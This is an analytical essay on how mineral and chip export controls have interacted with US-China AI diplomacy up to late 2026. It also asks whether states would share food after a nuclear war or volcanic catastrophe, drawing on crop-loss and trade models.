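In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with its coast guard near disputed islands. Traders soon reported that China, which then produced more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, had stopped shipping them to Japan. Beijing denied ordering a ban, and economists who later checked Japanese import records found no uniform fall. China had already cut its export quotas for all countries in July. Japan responded much as food and fuel importers have, by lending money to an Australian producer and using less rare earth material. It also joined the United States and the European Union in a case against China at the World Trade Organization, which they won in 2014. China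 broke off ministerial contacts with Japan in 2010 over the captain's detention, not over rare earths.

In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. It expanded these controls in October 2023 and December 2024. China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, and banned sales of both to the United States the day after the December 2024 expansion.

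China made its strongest move in 2025. In April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and within weeks some carmakers abroad had to stop production lines. At the end of September the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. On 9 October China announced much wider rare-earth controls, including case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses. Three weeks later the two presidents agreed a truce, under which China suspended the October controls for a year and the United States suspended its September rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

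In January 2026 the United States relaxed its export policy on some older AI chips. It began judging licence applications for China case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions in the Federal Register both protect American supply and limit China's access. Exporters have to show that sales to China will not take factory capacity away from chips of the same or a better grade for American users. Shipments of a product to China also cannot exceed half of what the company ships to users in the United States. If Americans buy 600,000 of a chip, China can have up to 300,000. If Americans then move to a newer model and buy only 100,000 of the old one, China's limit falls to 50,000 even if plenty are unsold, so the rule can restrict China's access when there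 is no shortage at home.

China's helium export ban fits the shortage explanation much better. Attacks on Qatar's main gas complex led the state energy company to halt production in March, which shut three helium plants and cut world supply by about 30 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *China bans helium exports amid global shortage* (2026). Russia also restricted its helium exports. China buys more than 85 per cent of its helium abroad, so if its imports fell in line with world supply, it lost about 26 per cent of the helium it normally uses (0.3 × 85).

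China banned helium exports on 10 July, after the Strait of Hormuz closed again. Six days later, a commerce ministry spokesman said the aim was to "safeguard domestic supply" and that the ministry would adjust the policy as conditions changed (Nurmamat, 2026, *Helium squeeze*). The economist Gary Ng told ABC News that the motive was probably supply, not politics, and that the effect abroad might be small because China exports little helium. His explanation of the motive would be less plausible if the ban outlasted the shortage.

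### AI diplomacy while the controls tightened

If supply fights damage AI governance, talks should thin out or stop after each new round of controls. The dates show no such pattern.

| Period | Chips and minerals | AI diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | US extends chip controls | China joins the Bletchley declaration on AI safety, and the two presidents agree to hold AI talks |
| May 2024 | US announces higher tariffs on Chinese chips | First official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva, the same day |
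| November–December 2024 | US extends controls, and China bans gallium sales to it | The presidents endorse human control over the use of nuclear weapons, two weeks before the new controls |
| 2025 | Rare-earth controls, then a truce | The UN creates a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI |
| May–September 2026 | US tightens rules on Chinese-owned firms abroad, and China bans helium exports | The US and China agree on an AI dialogue and an incident channel |
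| October–November 2026 | US tightens rules on rented computing power | The presidents agree to keep humans in military AI decisions |

The Geneva talks are the best evidence that controls do harm. The Chinese delegation protested there against American restrictions, while the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI. The two sides set no date for another round and held none before President Biden left office. But they had agreed to the talks within a month of the October 2023 controls. Six months after Geneva, in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government withdrew from that statement after the chip and gallium restrictions in December.

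The United States and China resumed talks on AI in September 2026 through trade officials. China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The United States proposed that each country warn the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although they are the issue China has pressed hardest to reopen (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

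China accepted the channel anyway. By 26 September both governments had announced it, along with a regular dialogue, in nearly identical words, though the American text used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The same package extended the tariff truce and included a Chinese promise to buy American coal, according to *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026).

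Controls tightened again within weeks. In October the United States ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry protested, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access to chips. Data centres abroad that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify the end users, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil require extra licensing, according to Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

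China's commerce ministry replied that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Its statement did not mention the AI dialogue. Two days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen as planned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved, and that competition over AI would not affect this (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

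### How much the record can show

China cancelled climate and military talks in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but it has shown more restraint over the AI talks. In the chip dispute it has mostly retaliated by restricting mineral exports, which hurt American manufacturers and gave it something to bargain with. Beijing also seems to want AI talks for its own reasons. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold the technology back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

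The timing is less reassuring than it looks, because governments choose when to tighten controls. Trump suggested in November that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China, Tang reports. If officials hold back the measures most likely to wreck a summit, the fact that summits go ahead is weak evidence that those measures would have been harmless. Here the spillover may have run in the opposite direction, with the wish for good relations weakening the controls.

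The agreements are also limited. The White House has not explained what kind of incident would call for an alert or what the alert would contain (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a speech before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Neither measure would slow AI development in either country, and the two governments have not agreed to the inspections of data centres or limits on training that would.

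Placing AI talks under the trade consultations also means that the same officials now handle tariffs, minerals and AI, so a collapse of the trade truce could end the AI dialogue even if nobody intended it to. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the truce expires in January 2027, which will test how far the AI talks depend on trade.

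In 2024, while the chip and gallium controls were in force, the UN General Assembly adopted one resolution on AI led by the United States and another led by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. In August 2025 the Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue among governments, whose first full meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026. It appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. That month, 35 of the 85 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed a declaration on military AI, but the United States and China both declined to.

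American opposition at the UN comes from a general dislike of international control over AI. A White House adviser had already told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected such control outright. China's controls on minerals such as gallium may have strengthened the feeling that AI is a race, but the United States would very probably have voted the same way without them.

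### The argument that supply fights destroy trust

A serious AI agreement would require the United States and China to show each other some of what they are building, and perhaps to slow down. China would have to believe that the United States wanted safety and not just to stay ahead, and chip controls make that hard to believe. According to AsiaOne, Bessent has argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead. If the United States then proposed a cap on the size of training runs, a Chinese official who had heard that argument could reasonably suspect that the cap was meant to keep China in second place.

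The controls also affect countries outside the rivalry. The January 2025 rule, which Washington later abandoned, gave 18 allies and partners easy access to advanced chips and limited access for most others. The November 2026 rule imposes extra licensing requirements on Singapore and Malaysia, although both had announced investigations into possible chip diversion only days earlier. Governments that helped and still faced new restrictions may be less willing to help again.

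But distrust between the United States and China has many other causes, which lifting the controls would not remove. The Cold War is also evidence against the argument, because the United States and its allies withheld many goods, including advanced computers, from the Soviet Union from about 1950, and the two superpowers still negotiated limits on nuclear tests, missiles and warheads. The comparison is imperfect because those treaties did not limit computers. With AI, the United States would be denying China the same chips that an agreement might regulate, so each side could more easily mistake a safety rule for an economic weapon.

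### The argument that control makes agreements possible

The opposite view is that AI would be almost impossible to regulate by treaty if its inputs were cheap and common. Software is easy to copy and hide, but chips come from a handful of factories that could record each one. Large data centres need buildings, cooling and power lines that inspectors and satellites can find.

Suppose an agreement banned training runs of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice achieves 40 per cent of that, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. To finish a run at the limit in that time would take about 290,000 such chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw around 400 megawatts, roughly the average use of 300,000 American homes, which would be very difficult to hide. But if better methods later achieved the same result with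 a third of the operations, fewer than 100,000 chips would be enough, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

Export controls already provide some of the tools a treaty on AI would need. The November rule makes certain data centres identify their users, and bills in the US Senate would have the government track chips after they are sold, according to Tang. But these measures give information only to the US government. A treaty would also have to let Chinese inspectors learn about American data centres, which no export rule does.

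Control of chips could also give the United States something to offer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and are promised access to civilian nuclear technology. An AI agreement could similarly trade chips for inspections. The United States has so far refused to make that trade, and Greer kept chip controls out of the September talks. In 2025 China used its rare earths to get the United States to suspend an export rule and lower tariffs, but it did not get an agreement about AI.

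Using this kind of leverage also weakens it. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy, because it was developing its own, though he thought China was many years behind. If most Chinese models came to run on Chinese chips, inspectors would learn little from tracking American ones, and offering more of them would be a weaker incentive. Anyone who values chip controls as a route to an agreement therefore has a reason to seek that agreement soon.

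On present evidence, the trust argument better explains why AI agreements remain shallow than whether talks happen. The verification argument is technically sound, but governments have not tried the verification it describes. The danger of AI may matter more than trust or verification. The September agreement followed weeks of public calls for stricter regulation, and American officials had reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks in the talks. Both governments could see a risk to themselves, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

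### What the helium ban adds

China's helium ban is the only case in the record that directly tests whether an emergency shortage damages AI diplomacy, and it is a weak test. The United States produces a great deal of helium and had little reason to resent the ban, so it is not surprising that the two countries agreed on an incident channel eleven weeks later. Chipmakers in South Korea, Japan and Taiwan depend more on imports, but they bought little of their helium from China. A Taiwanese ban on chip exports during a blockade or an earthquake would be a much stronger test, because nearly every country developing advanced AI would lose a supply of chips that it could not replace for years.

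### Could governments hoard the models themselves?

Governments have already restricted AI models for security reasons. According to Hogan Lovells, the January 2025 rule placed worldwide controls on the weights of some advanced models (the numbers a model learns in training). In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026). The American order of October 2026 kept Chinese models out of government offices, and the November rule restricted access to chips. None of these measures reserved a model for domestic users because it was in short supply.

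Unlike diesel, an AI model can be shared without leaving its owner with less, but running it takes chips and electricity. In a severe shortage of computing power, a government could order companies to serve its own hospitals, banks and army first, much as governments gave their own citizens priority for vaccines. Foreign customers could lose access within minutes, and they could not have stockpiled it in advance. Affected countries that host large data centres could retaliate by shutting out the inspectors on whom an AI agreement would depend.

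## Would states share food after a global catastrophe?

Hoarding could make a catastrophe more likely. It could also determine how many people die after one, because a large nuclear war or volcanic eruption could dim the sun and ruin harvests for years.

Past food crises are a poor guide to how states would act in a global catastrophe. Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues (2026) found in *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* that world crop production rarely fell by more than 5 per cent in any year between 1961 and 2023. A typical country's production fell by about 30 per cent in its worst year, but a country whose harvest failed could nearly always buy food from others. No modern government has had to decide whether to export food when harvests were failing almost everywhere.

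### How many would starve without trade

Cities burning in a nuclear war could send soot so high that rain would not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight and cool the Earth's surface for about a decade. In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and her colleagues estimated how six such wars would affect food supplies. In the smallest, between India and Pakistan, 100 weapons produce 5 million tonnes of soot, and world crop production falls by 7 per cent over the first five years after the war. In the largest, between Russia and the United States and its allies, 4,400 weapons produce 150 million tonnes of soot, and crop production falls by around 90 per cent in the third and fourth years.

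The estimates of deaths from hunger assume that international trade stops because governments feed their own people first, as Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* explains. Each country must then live on what it produces. The estimates also assume that, within each country, as many people as possible get 1,911 kilocalories a day, enough to stay alive and keep working, while the rest get nothing, and that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals.

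| Soot, in million tonnes | People without food after two years, with no trade | Could world production feed everyone if countries shared it evenly? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 255 million | Yes |
| 16 | 926 million | Yes, if households halved their waste |
| 27 | 1.4 billion | Yes, if households wasted nothing |
| 47 | 2.5 billion | Yes, if households wasted nothing and people ate all the crops now fed to animals |
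| 150 | 5.3 billion | No |

These figures are for the 6.7 billion people alive in 2010 in the countries studied. In every case up to 47 million tonnes, the world would still produce enough food to keep everyone alive, so most of the deaths would depend on what people did with the food.

Ending trade would cause hunger even without a war. By the same calculation, countries living on their own production in 2010 could have fed only 94.8 per cent of their people, leaving about 350 million without food. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war scenario, which assumes that people eat half of the animal feed. Most of the deaths in that scenario therefore result from the assumption that trade stops rather than from the cold.

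But sharing food evenly would require much more than open borders. The world produced more than enough food in 2020, yet between 720 and 811 million people were undernourished.

Other researchers also assume that trade stops, but they don't base this assumption on evidence. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) leaves out trade because it examines what the United States could do alone. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, treats the end of trade as a worst case. Scientists also disagree about how much soot cities would produce. According to *Extinction of the human species*, Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and milder effects.

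### What changes if trade continues

In 2020, Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues used several crop models to study the smallest war. Over five years, maize production fell by an average of 13 per cent, wheat by 11, soybeans by 17 and rice by 3. They then modelled how these losses would affect food stocks and trade, using a network based on trade in 2007 and 2008. Stocks and trade absorbed most of the shock in the first year, but as poor harvests continued, stocks ran down and the shortage spread to poorer importers. By the fifth year, maize and wheat supplies were down by more than 20 per cent in 71 countries with a combined population of 1.3 billion.

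Farmers and buyers would also respond to higher prices. *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of nuclear war* (Hochman, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) puts the same crop losses into a model of the world economy. When trade worked well in the model, the world's food supply fell by only a few per cent, partly because farmers moved land to the crops that had become scarce. When exporters kept food at home and trade became unstable, the damage was several times greater.

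A 2021 draft of that work, *Economic incentives modify agricultural impacts of a regional nuclear war*, gives reason to treat the milder result with caution. In one scenario, the world's corn harvest fell by only about 1 per cent in the second to fifth years. According to the draft, this may be too optimistic because the model lets farmers switch crops immediately and at no cost.

Exports from the worst-hit regions also shrank in this model, although no government banned them. Prices rose most where harvests were worst, so farmers there sold more of their crop at home. Part of this result comes from the model's assumption that buyers prefer home-grown food. Still, a fall in exports after a catastrophe would not prove that governments were hoarding.

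The losses in the largest war would be much harder for trade to absorb. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes*, found that a severe loss of sunlight could cut food imports by 50 to 100 per cent in many countries. Several of these researchers work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which researches ways to feed people after such events.

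In *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, other ALLFED researchers (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues) compared the same catastrophe with and without food trade. They assumed 150 million tonnes of soot and calculated how much of the world's minimum food needs each combination of measures could meet.

| Measures taken | No food trade | Food trade continues |
|---|---|---|
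| Less waste, and crops for animals and biofuel gradually go to people | 29% | 52% |
| The same, plus rationed stocks and people fed before animals | 51% | 69% |
| The same, plus new sources of food on a large scale | 68% | 109% |

The new food sources include seaweed, greenhouse crops, cold-tolerant plants, sugar made from plant fibre in converted paper mills, and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas.

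In a world of 8 billion people, trade would feed about 1.4 billion more if governments rationed food but had no new sources of it. If they also had new sources, trade would feed about 2.6 billion more, which is everyone who would otherwise starve. Preparation would matter even more than trade. Without trade, it would raise the share of food needs met from 15 per cent to 68 per cent. Preparation might also help to keep trade going, because countries that can produce more food are more likely to export some.

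These are best cases because Rivers and colleagues leave out continuing conflict, food riots, economic collapse and the loss of trade in other goods, such as fertiliser and seed. They also measure whether enough food exists, not whether hungry people can buy it. *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock* (Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues, 2026) estimates that cereal prices could rise more than tenfold after a long fall in harvests. At ten times the current price, a family that now spends 30 per cent of its income on cereals would need three times its whole income to buy the same amount. Keeping trade open would not save such families unless someone also gave them food or money.

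### Two regions with a good and a bad harvest

An example shows why governments might share food in a moderate shortage but not in an extreme one. Suppose two regions, West and East, have 100 million people each, and one unit of food keeps a million people alive for a year. Each region therefore needs 100 units a year. West grows 130 and East grows 60.

If West keeps everything, 40 million people starve in East while West has 30 units to spare. If West sends only those 30 units, East is still 10 units short. If they share all the food equally, each has 95 units, and nobody has to starve as long as people in both West and East can get by on 5 per cent less.

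Now suppose that West grows 90 units and East grows 40.

| Harvests | West keeps everything | The regions share equally |
|---|---|---|
| West 130, East 60 | 40 million starve, all in East | Nobody starves if rations fall by 5% |
| West 90, East 40 | 10 million starve in West and 60 million in East | 35 million starve in each |

With harvests of 90 and 40, 70 million people starve whether or not the regions share, assuming that each region gives some people full rations and others none. (If everyone got 65 per cent of what they needed, many more might die.) Each unit that West sends saves a million people in East but starves a million in West. Few governments would agree to that, and if West refused, it would not be hoarding, because its harvest is already less than it needs.

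The example covers only one year, but soot could affect harvests for ten. Suppose West grows 130 this year and expects 90 in each of the next three. It would be 10 units short in each of those years, so it has good reason to store its whole surplus of 30 while people in East starve. If its harvests then recover sooner than expected, those people will have died while West stored food it did not need. Accurate forecasts could save lives by showing governments how much they can safely export. Hinge and colleagues also found that good forecasts of the shock's severity were critical to protecting the poor.

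After a catastrophe, some countries would probably still have food to spare. Trade adds 18 percentage points in the version of the ALLFED model with rationing but no new foods, and most of that gain has to come from places or months with more food than people there need. Australia is the clearest candidate for a surplus, because the cooling does relatively little harm to its wheat. But if only a few countries had a surplus, many others would depend on those countries' governments, which might also be facing large numbers of refugees.

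### Would governments with food to spare export it?

Governments have often banned food exports during shortages far smaller than a global catastrophe would cause. Rivers and colleagues think most food trade could stop after a nuclear war unless countries had agreed beforehand to keep it going. The threat of losing a trading partner would also deter export bans less than usual, because a government that might not survive the winter would care little about next year's trade. Its more immediate fear would be collapse at home, because hungry people might riot or unpaid soldiers might desert.

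The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) predicts worse panic and hoarding than during COVID-19. The largest food exporters might also be among the hardest hit. Crops in Russia and the United States suffer severely in Xia's scenarios, and in the largest war those two countries are also fighting each other, and their ports may be destroyed. By contrast, a volcanic eruption would leave most ports intact, along with whatever trust existed before it.

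However, very few countries can grow much food without help from others. New Zealand could probably feed its own people, but it imports all of its refined fuel. Suppose one country, West, would lose 30 per cent of its harvest without fuel and fertiliser from another, East. Even with a harvest of only 90 units, West would lose 27 units next year by refusing to trade. Sending East 10 units of food in exchange for the fuel and fertiliser would leave West 17 units ahead over the two years, but it would have 10 fewer units to eat this year, when its government is most afraid of revolt.

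People also help one another after disasters. Foreign donors promised more than $1.7 billion in aid after the 2022 floods in Pakistan, according to the National Academies, and American and Philippine volcano scientists worked more closely together after Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991. But each of these disasters struck one country while its helpers had plenty of food, as West does when it grows 130 units, so they are weak evidence of what donors would do if they were hungry too.

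The 1815 eruption of Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, is a closer comparison. It cooled the northern hemisphere and ruined harvests in western Europe and New England the following year. Several German states and Swiss cantons restricted sales of grain to their neighbours. Russia exported surplus grain, and Tsar Alexander I sent money to help the hungry in eastern Switzerland. States short of grain mostly kept what they had and those with plenty sold some, as we would expect from the two-region example. But this is one case from two centuries ago, when countries depended much less on imported food and fuel.

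There is almost no other direct evidence. The National Academies concluded that people's responses could make the outcome much worse or much better, and that existing data and models are too weak to predict which. Countries with food may be most likely to trade selectively, selling it to those that can offer fuel, fertiliser or military protection. Thailand and Russia chose among their customers in this way during the fuel shortage of 2026. Poor importers with nothing to exchange would then be in much the same position as Bengal in 1943.

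### When one disaster lets another loose

A catastrophe could also end cooperation that had been containing a different danger. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) describes how this might happen with *solar geoengineering* (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). In its scenario, countries spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere to offset global warming, at a cost of perhaps several billion dollars a year. The particles fall out within about five years, so the spraying can never stop for long. Meanwhile, greenhouse gases keep building up, and the particles mask more and more of the warming those gases would cause.

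If a pandemic or a nuclear war then destroyed the ability to keep hiding the warming, it would return at around 2 °C per decade, roughly ten times as fast as the world was warming when the paper was written.

The survivors of the first disaster would face this with far fewer resources. If trade between regions had ended, they would have to grow their own food while stocks of fuel and fertiliser ran out. The climate might change so quickly that farmers would not know what to plant, or would have no seed for crops suited to the new conditions. A nuclear war would also put soot in the air, so temperatures would first plunge and then climb steeply as the soot and the particles cleared. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, although they stress that nobody knows how well people would cope.

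Who does the spraying affects how easily it could be interrupted. If one small country ran the programme, a local war or a change of government could end it, but other countries would still have the means to take over. Only an enormous disaster could stop a programme run by a broad group of countries. Baum and colleagues judge that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 flu would have done so, because both left major industrial countries intact.

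Researchers still disagree about how serious and how manageable such a sudden stop would be, according to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics*. Sceptics point out that only an unusual disaster would ground every suitable aircraft and balloon for months yet leave enough people alive for the warming to matter.

In the main version of this scenario, cooperation ends because nobody can continue, so resentment over hoarding plays no part. This resembles an extreme form of the overload in Eyal's first mechanism. A smaller shortage, like the 2026 diesel shortage, could still turn the members of a geoengineering programme against one another. But one rich member could afford to continue the spraying alone, and it would have a strong reason to, because the sudden warming if it stopped would harm that member too.
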